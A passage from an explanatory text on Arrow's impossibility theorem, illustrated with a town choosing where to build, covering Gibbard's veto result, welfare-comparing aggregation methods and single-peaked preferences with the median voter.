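Suppose the town can build by the river, build on a hill, or build nothing, and its residents form three equal groups with these rankings:

1. River, hill, nothing
2. Hill, nothing, river
3. Nothing, river, hill

Two-thirds prefer the river to the hill, two-thirds prefer the hill to nothing, and two-thirds prefer nothing to the river. The majority's preferences go round in a circle. Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, when there are more than two options, no method of combining people's rankings can meet all of these conditions:

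- It works whatever rankings people submit.
- It always produces a ranking, never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Seeking consensus does not get around the theorem. Relaxing the second condition allows ties to be inconsistent with one another, but Allan Gibbard showed that every method this allows gives a veto to each member of some group. If the group includes everyone, the method requires unanimity, and it would rank building and not building as tied because some residents strictly prefer each option.

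But Arrow's theorem does not apply to the original vote, which had only two options. It also does not apply to the plain sum, maximin or the prioritarian sum, because they compare people's welfare and the theorem covers only methods that use rankings alone. In the encyclopedia's example of why these comparisons matter, taking money from rich Peter for poor Paul produces the same pattern of preferences as taking it from poor Peter for rich Paul, since each man wants more for himself. Rankings alone cannot distinguish the two transfers, just as the vote of 900 to 100 could not show whether the neighbours lived in shacks or villas.

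Some ways out also require no comparison of welfare. If discussion leads people to see the options along one scale, such as how much smoke to allow, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting among an odd number of people gives a consistent ranking. The encyclopedia cites evidence that deliberation sometimes moves people in this direction. The winner is then the favourite of the median voter, the person in the middle of the scale. If 900 of the town's residents want a factory with few limits and 100 want strict ones, the median voter is one of the 900, so the neighbours would still get the smoke even though the ranking is consistent.
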